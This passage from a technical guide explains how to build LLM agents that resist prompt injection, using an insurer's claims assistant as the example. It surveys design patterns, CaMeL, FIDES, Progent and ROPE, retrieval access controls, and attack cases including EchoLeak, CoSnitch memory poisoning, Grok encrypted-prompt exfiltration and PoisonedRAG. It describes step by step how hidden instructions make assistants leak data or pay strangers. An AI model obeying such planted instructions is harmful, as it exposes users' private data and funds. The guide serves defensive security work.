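The insurer cannot guarantee that its model will ignore the next hidden instruction, but it can build the application so that a model that obeys one can do little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle behind such designs as a requirement that, once a model has taken in untrusted content, it must be "*impossible* for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. At the insurer, these would include paying a fraudster or sending a reply that contains someone else's details.

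The principle covers the model's output as well as its tool calls. A draft reply containing a link that sends data to an outside server would violate it, as would a saved note that later misleads the assistant.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. They describe six patterns for building narrower agents that could do useful work and still resist injection.

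### The six patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order, or send them to the page for changing a password. Text hidden in an order record can't influence the model, because the record goes straight to the customer. A hostile message can still make the model choose the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for whoever is asking. The chatbot can't discuss the results, and developers have to add each new action by hand.

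An agent that follows the plan-then-execute pattern lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. The pattern also doesn't protect a user who has pasted an injection into her own request. Its main drawback is that the agent can't change its plan when it learns something new. This is awkward for a claims assistant, which doesn't know what a claim requires until it has read the email about it.

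The map-reduce pattern, named after a method of splitting up large computations, processes each file separately. For example, an agent may have to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Ordinary code, or another model that sees only those yes-or-no answers, then collects the matching files. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect how the application treats the other files. The pattern requires one model call per file, and because no model reads two files together, it wouldn't suit checking whether an invoice matches a photo.

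The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the task is to reply to an address mentioned in a document, the quarantined model finds the address and ordinary code stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model requests an email to VAR1 without seeing the address, and the code fills it in when sending the email. Injected instructions therefore don't reach the model that has the tools, but they can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model also can't make decisions that depend on reading the untrusted text.

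In code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program instead of a simple plan. The program can include loops, conditions and calls to a quarantined model. For the schedule example, it would read the calendar, have a quarantined model tidy the entries and email the result to the boss. As with a simple plan, a malicious entry can change the email's content but not its recipient. The model has to foresee every situation the program might encounter, so the pattern requires a capable model and well-documented tools.

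Context minimisation limits what a hostile user can do by deleting the user's message before the model writes its answer. For example, someone might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to grant a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the application then deletes the message. The instruction can distort the search, but it is no longer in the model's context when the model quotes a price. Deleting the message also removes useful details, such as a remark that the customer has three children and a dog. The pattern does not protect against instructions hidden in the database.

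### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a detailed version of code-then-execute that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Suppose a handler asks a CaMeL version of the claims assistant to pay the invoice in claim 8812. The privileged model sees the handler's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the claim. It writes a program, which in simplified form might be:

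```
claim   = get_claim(8812)
total   = quarantined_model("What is the total?", claim.invoice, number)
account = get_customer(claim.customer).bank_account
start_payment(account, total)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and attaches labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these labels record the value's sources and who may read it. In this example, the total comes from the claimant's invoice and the account from the customer database. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the requested call with its labelled values and returns "allow" or "deny". The insurer could write a policy that allows payments only to accounts from the customer database.

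If the invoice contains an instruction to pay a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model has no tools and the program accepts only a number from it. The worst it can do is return the wrong amount, such as 500 instead of 320. If the privileged model had instead written a program that took the account number from the invoice, where repairers often print one, the program would run until the payment step. The policy would then block the payment because of the account number's label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) demonstrates this labelling in a CaMeL-style email program, where a recipient's address extracted from an untrusted email stays marked as untrusted.

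*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within the threat model that CaMeL's developers set.

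CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. If the insurer's model bill rose in proportion, it would go from 2,000 euros a month (an illustrative figure) to about 5,600 euros. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and prompt-based defences in its own AgentDojo tests, because a task may involve writing a program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

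CaMeL's guarantee leaves out several kinds of harm. Its developers did not try to prevent misleading text, so a poisoned document can still lead to a false summary. Untrusted data can also determine which part of a program runs. If the program pays invoices under 500 euros and sends larger ones to a handler, an attacker can bypass the handler by forging a total of 499 euros. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering. They don't count it as a breach because the attacker has only chosen between steps already in the program.

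They do accept two flaws in CaMeL's software that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified. The interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, if a program sets a claim's priority to "high" whenever the email mentions an injury, the word "high" may still be labeled trusted even though the email determined it. CaMeL also retries programs that fail, and the pattern of failures can reveal information.

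### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL is one use of information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks actions that would send it where its label doesn't allow. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes another, a Microsoft system called FIDES. In FIDES, the model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance, and the system labels everything the model reads.

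FIDES uses one kind of label to record whether data is trusted and another to list who may read it. When it combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. Suppose only claims handlers and Ms Adler may read her record, and only claims handlers and Mr Baum may read his. Only the handlers may then read a text based on both records, so FIDES would block an email to Ms Adler that drew on Mr Baum's record.

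In a simple labelling system, one untrusted email taints the whole conversation, and the agent is then allowed to do almost nothing. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables that the planning model can pass on without reading, and leaves trusted results visible. If the planning model needs to know something about a hidden email, a quarantined model can answer in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let it influence an important action while still blocking free text from the same email.

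With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were switched off, so the labels' usefulness depends on how well the policies are written. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more using o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. An assessor can test for this by feeding in an unlabelled document and checking whether the agent is allowed to act on it.

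*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. Rules state which tools the agent may call and with what values, and the checkpoint blocks all other calls. Progent doesn't track where data came from. An LLM writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the task proceeds. A solver, which is conventional logic software, then checks whether a change would permit anything new. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the agent's permissions, but any expansion needs approval.

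Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so Progent requests approval to add the tools for reading emails and posting messages. If a later email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the rule-writing model might be fooled into proposing the email-sending tool. The solver would classify this as an expansion, and the approver could refuse it.

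On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of permissions automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. The reduction therefore came mainly from the rules that the LLM wrote, because requiring approval before permissions can grow gives little protection when approval is automatic. The first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, and only 6 per cent of changes were expansions.

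The table compares the three systems. Their developers used different models and settings, so the results don't show which is the most secure.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it decides the steps | Before reading any data | One at a time | One at a time |
| Tracks where values came from | Yes | Yes | No |
| AgentDojo result | No successful attacks within its threat model | No successful attacks with suitable policies | 1.0% of attacks succeeded |
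| Change to an existing agent | Rewrite it | Replace its planning software | Add a checkpoint in front of its tools |

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a mostly NVIDIA team, argues that fixed plans break too easily. A missing piece of software or a tool that has changed can stop the agent even when nobody is attacking it. A programmer looking for a bug also can't say in advance which files she will need to open. The paper concludes that general-purpose agents must be able to revise both their plans and their permissions.

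They add that the problem barely affects AgentDojo scores, because only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require such a revision. An agent that failed all six could still score about 94 per cent. CaMeL's score of 77 per cent therefore shows that it copes with tasks that are mostly predictable, but is little evidence of how it handles the rest. Peters-Gill and colleagues favour CaMeL but support this criticism. In their tests, most of its failures on harmless tasks occurred because the program was fixed before the agent had seen the data.

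Revising a plan lets untrusted data influence it. Xiang and colleagues object that Progent shows raw tool results to the model that rewrites its rules, so an attacker can target that model. They would still let a model judge some changes, but show it only a short, structured description of each one. At the insurer, the judging model might see "add tool: refund; reason: duplicate payment" without the email that prompted it. An attacker would have much less opportunity to persuade the model, though it could still be wrong.

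*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the NVIDIA paper, describes a system meant to avoid the choice between a fixed plan and a judge that can be persuaded. The system lets the agent choose its own steps but checks where important values came from before any action that changes something. For example, a payment's recipient might have to appear in the user's request, a protected record or a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named. A model selects these rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, and ordinary code enforces them.

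The developers of *ROPE*, a rival to Progent, tested both defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable tasks than AgentDojo. With no attacks, an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 36.7 per cent with *ROPE* and 6.7 per cent with Progent. When the agent was attacked, 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against *ROPE*. Although these figures come from a competitor, the size of the drop suggests that Progent's good record on AgentDojo doesn't carry over to less predictable work.

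Xiang and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose agents, excluding those with a predefined workflow. Small insurance claims mostly follow a predefined workflow, because someone has to check the policy, the damage and the price every time. An insurer can therefore accept a fixed sequence of steps and pass exceptions to a claims handler, but a company building a research assistant or a coding agent can't.

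### How the designs hold up under attack

Most results so far come from fixed attacks, which had also made filters look strong. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent. Their injections presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without a defence and 4.2 per cent of the time with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6 per cent.

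That is encouraging but weak evidence. The adaptive attack may have performed worse than the standard one because it was a poor attack, and Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its polite wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They used one attack template and only eight user tasks from each of three sets, and in one of those sets no attack worked even without a defence. They also develop security tools based on the same approach as Progent. They have not yet tested an attack that uses only the agent's permitted actions, which would be a harder test.

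Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under standard attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Some of the drop in completed tasks may be due to the small model, which also had to write the rules. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write them and reported little loss.

In October, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results in *INFUSE*. Their benchmark covers agents that type commands into a computer's terminal for tasks such as fixing bugs and installing software. They adapted Progent and CaMeL to this setting and tested each with five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the change in attack success was too small to distinguish from chance. In the tenth, Progent appeared to raise the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent. The 6.5 per cent figure may be too low, because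 a spending limit cut short many of that model's runs in the main benchmark.

The adapted Progent also made the agents far less useful. GPT-4o-mini completed 54 per cent of tasks without it and 17 per cent with it. Nguyen and colleagues recorded task completion for four models, three of which completed 64 to 75 per cent fewer tasks with the adapted Progent.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that these results apply only to their own adaptations. They kept only CaMeL's idea of fixing a policy before the agent reads untrusted data, and didn't build its interpreter or quarantined model. Progent normally checks named tools with separate values, such as a recipient and an amount. A terminal command is a single line of text that can do almost anything, so their version of Progent had to split each command into parts and estimate what it would do. The experiment suggests that these controls depend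 on narrow tools, but it doesn't refute CaMeL. The insurer should give its assistant a function that pays a given claim, and never one that runs arbitrary commands on the payment system.

In the same benchmark, telling the agent to ignore instructions in files and terminal output reduced attack success from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. But these attacks were also static, so the result doesn't show that a good prompt protects better than a good design.

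### When one agent instructs another

A design that protects one agent may not protect several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

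The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. If the insurer added a refund agent, a line in a repair invoice could reach it in the same way.

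Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions, but it can only refer to the data by name and cannot read it. The data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool result.

Multi-CaMeL was tested with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately. None succeeded with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. However, the attacks were not adaptive, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

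Most of the loss in usefulness came from CaMeL itself. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models seem to write better programs, so the loss may continue to shrink.

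### Redesigning the claims assistant

The insurer doesn't need a model to plan its work, because the steps for a small claim hardly vary. It can write the program itself and use models only to read and write. (The details of this design are illustrative.)

1. Code gives each incoming email a claim number and separates the attachments.
2. A quarantined model with no tools and no memory reads the email and its attachments and fills in a form with five fields.
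3. Ordinary code checks each field against the insurer's records.
4. If every check succeeds, code passes the claim number and the amount to the payment component, which contains no model. That component takes the bank account from the customer's record.
5. If any check fails, the claim goes to a handler.

| Field | What the form accepts | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy number | Nine digits | The policy is in force and belongs to the authenticated sender |
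| Kind of damage | One of 12 listed kinds | The policy covers it |
| Repair date | A date | It falls within the policy period and the last 90 days |
| Invoice number | Up to 12 letters or digits | No earlier claim used it |
| Total | 0.01 to 500.00 euros | It is within the usual price range for that repair |

The form has no field for a bank account or a comment, so it cannot pass on an injected instruction to pay a stranger. The invoice number is the only field that accepts letters, and code compares it with earlier claims without showing it to another model. Adding a free-text "notes" field would remove much of this protection if a later model read it. An assessor should therefore list every value that reaches the payment component and ask where each one came from.

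Replies need a separate process, because a useful reply has to respond to what the claimant wrote. Another model without tools can read the email and that one customer's record and draft an answer for a handler to check. Code then sends the answer only to the address on file. A hidden instruction could still produce a misleading draft, but the draft couldn't include another customer's details, because the model never receives them.

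With this design, the insurer can automate fewer claims. A claim with two invoices, or with one in Swiss francs, won't fit the form. If the insurer pays 10,000 claims a month and 30 per cent of them are unusual, handlers will have to process 3,000.

One remaining attack doesn't require a hidden instruction. A customer whose windscreen is intact sends an invoice for 480 euros with a plausible date and a new invoice number, and the code pays her because every field is valid. She could get the same result by altering a genuine invoice for 320 euros, or by hiding text in it that makes the quarantined model read 480, so the injection gives her no more power than submitting a false invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly note that in map-reduce, a malicious file can make the model classify it as an invoice, but the attacker could equally have supplied a real invoice.

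Strictly speaking, the redesigned assistant still breaks the principle, because a stranger's email can trigger a payment. Limiting the fields doesn't change that. A total of up to 500 euros in whole cents has 50,000 possible values, which is less information than three typed characters and too little to hold an instruction, but an attacker can still use it to steal 500 euros. Labels wouldn't help either, because the amount of a genuine claim also comes from an untrusted invoice. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks like this, in which untrusted content has to trigger an important action, as the deepest open problem for these designs.

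The insurer has to treat what remains as insurance fraud. It can phone the repairer, ask for photos of the damage or inspect a random sample of cars. It still needs a person to approve payments or a limit on how much it can pay out without approval.

An assessor can measure the remaining exposure without writing any injections. In a test system, the insurer replaces the quarantined model with a small program that always returns the most harmful values the form accepts, as if an attacker controlled the model completely. The assessor then submits claims from one test customer until a control stops them. If 12 claims of 500 euros go through, one dishonest customer can take 6,000 euros. If any money reaches an account that isn't on the customer's record, the design has failed.

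### Choosing a pattern

The recommendations in the table are judgements based on how each pattern works. No published test compares all six on the same applications.

| Application | Suitable design | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that directs customers to the right page | Action-selector | Trigger the wrong action from the list | No answers beyond the list |
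| Public chatbot that looks up products and prices | Context minimisation | Distort the search | Forgets details of the question |
| Sorting of CVs, invoices or reviews | Map-reduce | Misrepresent their own document | No model compares documents |
| Assistant that summarises documents for employees | Dual LLM | Make a summary misleading | The planning model can't react to the text |
| Email and calendar assistant with clear requests | Plan-then-execute, or code-then-execute for longer tasks | Change what a message says | Can't add steps it didn't foresee |
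| Claims or invoice processing with payments | Quarantined model that fills in typed fields, with ordinary code for the rest | Submit a false but well-formed claim | Unusual cases need a person |
| Team of agents | Separate channels for instructions and data | Steer the choice between planned steps | More failed tasks, especially with weaker models |
| Coding or research agent | No pattern covers the whole task; origin checks, narrow tools and human approval reduce the risk | Misuse any action the agent is allowed to take | Frequent interruptions, or a higher risk |

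## Controlling what the model reads, remembers and outputs

In the redesigned claims assistant, a hidden instruction can't put Mr Baum's bank details into a reply to Ms Adler, because the model that drafts the reply never receives his record. In any assistant that searches documents, the model can repeat anything in its context, so the application has to work out what the person asking is allowed to see before it assembles the context.

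### Why the check comes before the model

A vector store returns the passages closest in meaning to a question, regardless of who owns them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often this exposes other people's documents. They put 300 synthetic documents from three departments into one system and ran 300 queries in which someone from one department asked about another's documents. Adding a permission check cut the share of queries that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100 per cent to zero.

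Arceo and Narsing also tried 90 queries containing prompt injections. Without the check, between 62 and 80 per cent of these retrieved another department's data. None did with the check on, because the store withheld forbidden passages regardless of the prompt. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Both researchers work for Red Hat and were testing their own framework. They used a mock login system, so the result shows that the check can work but not that a real company's permissions are correct.

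The check has to use the permissions of the person asking, because assistants often search with their own account, which can read whatever any user might need. At the insurer, an incoming email can start a search without a request from a handler. Code should then limit the search to the customer whose claim is open. The application should also start a new chat when a handler moves from Ms Adler's claim to Mr Baum's, because her record would otherwise stay in the context.

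A developer can let the model read everything and tell it what to keep confidential. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a detailed version of this approach in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. In one scenario, an assistant knows a man's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife wants to find it out. The system prompt tells the assistant to verify the identity of anyone requesting information and to obtain the man's consent. Under earlier attacks, such as faked consent, assistants with this kind of prompt leaked only 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of the protected items.

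Shim and colleagues then had the attacker invite the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. The assistant didn't treat this as a request for information, so it never asked for consent. In another attack, the attacker gave it a mixture of true and invented facts to tidy up, and the entries it refused to delete revealed which were true. The three new attacks leaked 43.8 to 75.6 per cent of the items, although none used prompt injection.

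Their own defence uses information-flow control to check every attempt to write or share data outside the conversation. It reduced leakage to between 0 and 3.3 per cent and scored 72.4 per cent for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. It still relies on a model to judge whether a text discloses a protected record, so it is weaker than withholding the record from the assistant.

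### Three ways to enforce permissions in a search

Suppose a claims handler asks whether the insurer has paid for windscreen repairs at a particular garage before. In this illustrative example, the store holds 50,000 passages from old claims, and she may read only the 2,000 that concern her own customers. The application is set to retrieve the five most relevant passages. The five most relevant passages she may read rank 3rd, 19th, 60th, 88th and 121st for relevance in the whole store.

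With no check, the top five passages enter the context, and four of them concern customers she has no right to see. The insurer could prevent this in three ways:

| Method | What her query returns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during the search | All five passages | A wrong or outdated label lets in a forbidden passage or hides a permitted one |
| Fetch the top 25, then filter | Two passages | It loses more relevant passages as the store grows |
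| Search a separate index for her team | All five, if the index is complete | It misses a customer she is covering for a colleague in another team |

Arceo and Narsing found that filtering after the search can miss nearly all the relevant passages. Their code fetched five times as many passages as it needed, then removed the forbidden ones. The share of relevant passages it found fell from 100 per cent in a store of 100 passages to 10 per cent at 1,000 and 0.2 per cent at 50,000. Nothing leaked, but an assistant that finds so little is useless, and its users will probably ask for wider permissions.

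Filtering during the search avoids this loss, but the database has to support it and the labels have to be right. If each passage is labelled with the name of the handler in charge, someone has to update the labels whenever a claim moves to another handler. The customer number is a safer label because it doesn't change. Code can then look up in the claims system which customers the handler may see at that moment. Some stores also follow links between records, for example from a claim to a garage and on to other claims, so checking only the first record isn't enough. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permission at every step.

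Separate indexes take up more space. As *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out, a passage that six roles are allowed to read has to be stored six times, and any correction has to be made in all six copies. The paper favours splitting the data when a user can read only a small part of it, and using one filtered index when the user can read most of it.

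Separate data stores make the most sense between companies. If a software supplier runs assistants for several insurers from one store, forgetting a single filter could expose one insurer's claims to another. Giving each insurer its own store and password would prevent that. Within a single insurer, one index of policy terms for all handlers and one filtered index of claims would probably be enough.

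To test this, an assessor can put a unique phrase in a test customer's record, log in as a handler who is not allowed to see that record, and ask about the phrase. The assessor should then check the model's context for the phrase, because the model could have received the record even if it refuses to answer.

### Poisoned documents and stolen embeddings

Read permissions don't protect a store from people who can write to it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose 100 questions and a wrong answer to each. For every question, they added five passages to a store of about 2.7 million texts. Each passage began with the question, so that the search would rank it highly, and continued with text an LLM had written to support the wrong answer. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the chosen wrong answer 97 per cent of the time.

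The attackers knew the exact questions in advance, which made their task easier than in most real attacks, and PaLM 2 is an old model. But the search returned only five passages, so false ones could take up all five. Even a much better model would then have had no genuine passage to compare them with.

The insurer therefore needs controls on what enters its store:

- **Write permissions.** Two named employees approve every change to the policy documents, and the assistant's own account cannot edit them.
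- **Source labels.** Code records who supplied each passage. A search for rules accepts only passages labelled as approved policy.
- **Separation.** Text that claimants wrote, including descriptions of old claims, goes into a different index from the rules.
- **Expiry.** Each rule has a start and end date, and code selects the version in force on the day of the damage. Deleting old versions would be a mistake, because late claims still depend on them.

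Embeddings need protection too, because the text behind them can be recovered. A team might leave them in an unprotected backup because they look like meaningless lists of numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to guess the text behind an embedding. The method embeds the guess, compares the result with the original embedding, corrects the guess and repeats. After training on about 5 million Wikipedia passages, it recovered 92 per cent of passages of up to 32 tokens word for word. From embeddings of clinical notes, it recovered 89 per cent of patients' full names.

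Longer passages were harder to recover exactly, and the attacker needs access to the model that made the embeddings. That access is not hard to get, because many companies use the same few commercial embedding models. The insurer should give its vector store and backups the same access rules and encryption as the customer records. Researchers have also proposed adding noise to the data or encrypting it in a way that still allows searching, but according to the survey of secure retrieval, these methods commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality.

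### Poisoned memory

A poisoned document affects people who ask about its subject, but a poisoned memory can affect everything a user does with the assistant. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) demonstrated memory poisoning on Microsoft's Copilot Personal. A researcher asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and also saved the attacker's text to the user's long-term memory.

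According to Varonis, a security company, that memory survived password changes and re-enrolment of the device, and would influence every later conversation until the user found and deleted it. The usual response to such an attack, resetting passwords and ending sessions, would therefore leave the attacker's instruction in place. In one demonstration, a planted memory made Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless.

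The best control is to give the claims assistant no memory between claims, since the claims system already records what happened. If the insurer wants the assistant to have a memory anyway, for example to remember that a customer prefers letters to emails, ordinary code should save a choice from a fixed list and never a sentence the model wrote. Each entry should belong to one customer, name its source and expire after a set period. Handlers should be able to see and delete entries, and the incident response team should know how to clear them all.

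### Secrets in the system prompt

Developers can make hidden context exposure, the leak of text that users aren't meant to see, more harmful by putting personal data in the system prompt. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes how xAI added each user's name, handle and region to the system prompt of its Grok chatbot after a researcher reported a way to leak data from the chatbot. An attack that had depended on what the user had typed could then always steal at least those details.

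A password in a system prompt is an unnecessary risk, because the model doesn't need it. The code that runs a look-up can fetch the password from a protected store and log in.

An authorisation rule in the model's instructions, such as "only team leaders may approve claims above 300 euros", is easy to mistake for a control. The model may misapply the rule, and anyone who can influence the model may get it to ignore the rule. The payment system should look up the handler's role and enforce the limit itself. The instructions can still include the rule so that the model can explain a refusal, but enforcement should not depend on the model following it.

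The developers can test the system prompt by imagining all of it published on the insurer's website. If that would let someone log in, get paid or see a record, the developers have to move the part that allows it into code.

### How output can leak data or run commands

A model's output is only text until another program acts on it. For example, a web address in the output can contain stolen data, and a program that loads the address sends that data to whoever runs the site.

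| Output | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Link | A click sends data to the attacker's server | Remove it, or allow only exact approved addresses |
| Image | The program sends the data without a click | Don't load images from outside |
| Web page code | A script runs in the handler's browser | Encode it, so that the browser displays the characters and doesn't execute them |
| Database query | It reads or deletes more than the task needs | Let the model fill in values in a query that developers wrote |
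| Program or command | It runs with the application's permissions | Run it in an isolated environment with no network access or passwords |

Fixed formats, like the form in the redesigned assistant, are the strongest of these controls because they can't contain a link or a command. Free text such as a draft reply can't have a fixed format, so the insurer should show drafts to handlers as plain text, with no images or active links.

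### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how several of these controls can fail in sequence. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the account by Aim Labs, the team that found it:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. They read like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's injection filter doesn't recognise them.
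2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. The search puts the email into the same context as internal files.
3. Copilot follows the email and writes confidential data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's output filter removes ordinary links but misses this one, which uses a less common notation.
4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's program tries to load it without waiting for a click.
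5. The program accepts images only from approved sites. The attacker has therefore routed the address through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetches the attacker's page and delivers the data.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported a severity score of 9.3 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

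Reddy and Gujral suggest marking external text and telling the model not to obey it. This is a form of spotlighting, which adaptive attackers have beaten almost every time. Two other defences don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Code that kept outside emails and confidential files in separate contexts would have stopped the attack at step 2, and a program that never loaded outside images would have stopped the automatic leak at step 4.

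### The disclosures of August 2026

Fourteen months later, researchers disclosed similar leaks in two assistants within a week. One was CoSnitch, which also included the memory flaw. When a victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website, Copilot ran a prompt that the attacker had written. It could then search the victim's connected email and calendar and fetch a web address containing the results. Varonis identifies the product as Copilot Personal, although some news reports named Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026.

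The other attack was on Grok. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that the attacker encrypted the instructions and put them on a web page with the key. A filter scanning the page found only meaningless characters, but Grok decrypted them while summarising the page and sent personal data to the attacker's address. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) lists names, locations and chat histories among the data at risk. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that the attack still worked, although xAI had known about it since June.

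In CoSnitch, the data leaked through Copilot's web page fetching before any answer appeared on the screen, so cleaning the answer would not have prevented the leak. A list of approved destinations has to cover every request the application makes, including requests from tools.

The list of approved destinations also needs testing. The Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak, another 2026 flaw in the business version of Copilot, in which an approved Bing service forwarded data much as Teams had in EchoLeak. The image also loaded before the output filter had finished. Approved destinations should therefore be exact addresses that can't fetch or redirect to others, and the application should display nothing until the filter has finished.

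Isolated environments for running code can fail as well. In August, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reported that a single Word document had broken out of Copilot's environment into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email the victim need not open. According to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that got past a documented block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November. An assessor should try to reach an outside test server from the isolated environment, because the documentation shows only what the block is supposed to do.

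The security companies that found CoSnitch and ReLeak sell products against such attacks. Both say they know of no criminal use, but this is only mildly reassuring because Varonis also says the stolen data leaves in requests that look like Copilot's normal traffic.

### Wrong answers that software acts on

A handler can correct a wrong answer if she notices it. When software acts on the answer without her review, an attacker who can predict or cause the mistake can profit from it. Suppose the claims assistant keeps classifying cracked sunroofs, which the policy excludes, as windscreens. The software would pay those claims, and a customer who noticed could claim again or tell others.

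The risk depends partly on how often a model guesses instead of responding "I don't know". To measure this, a tester can take the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly.

This rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 60 per cent of the rest, giving 60 wrong answers (the figures are illustrative). At 4 per cent, it would give 4 wrong answers and leave the other 96 questions for people. A more cautious model that knows less, with 700 correct answers and the same 4 per cent rate, would give 12 wrong answers and leave 288 questions for people. A test of general facts would also be a poor guide to the claims assistant's performance, because the assistant works from documents. The insurer should therefore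 measure both accuracy and guessing on its own policies, and include questions that the policies don't answer.

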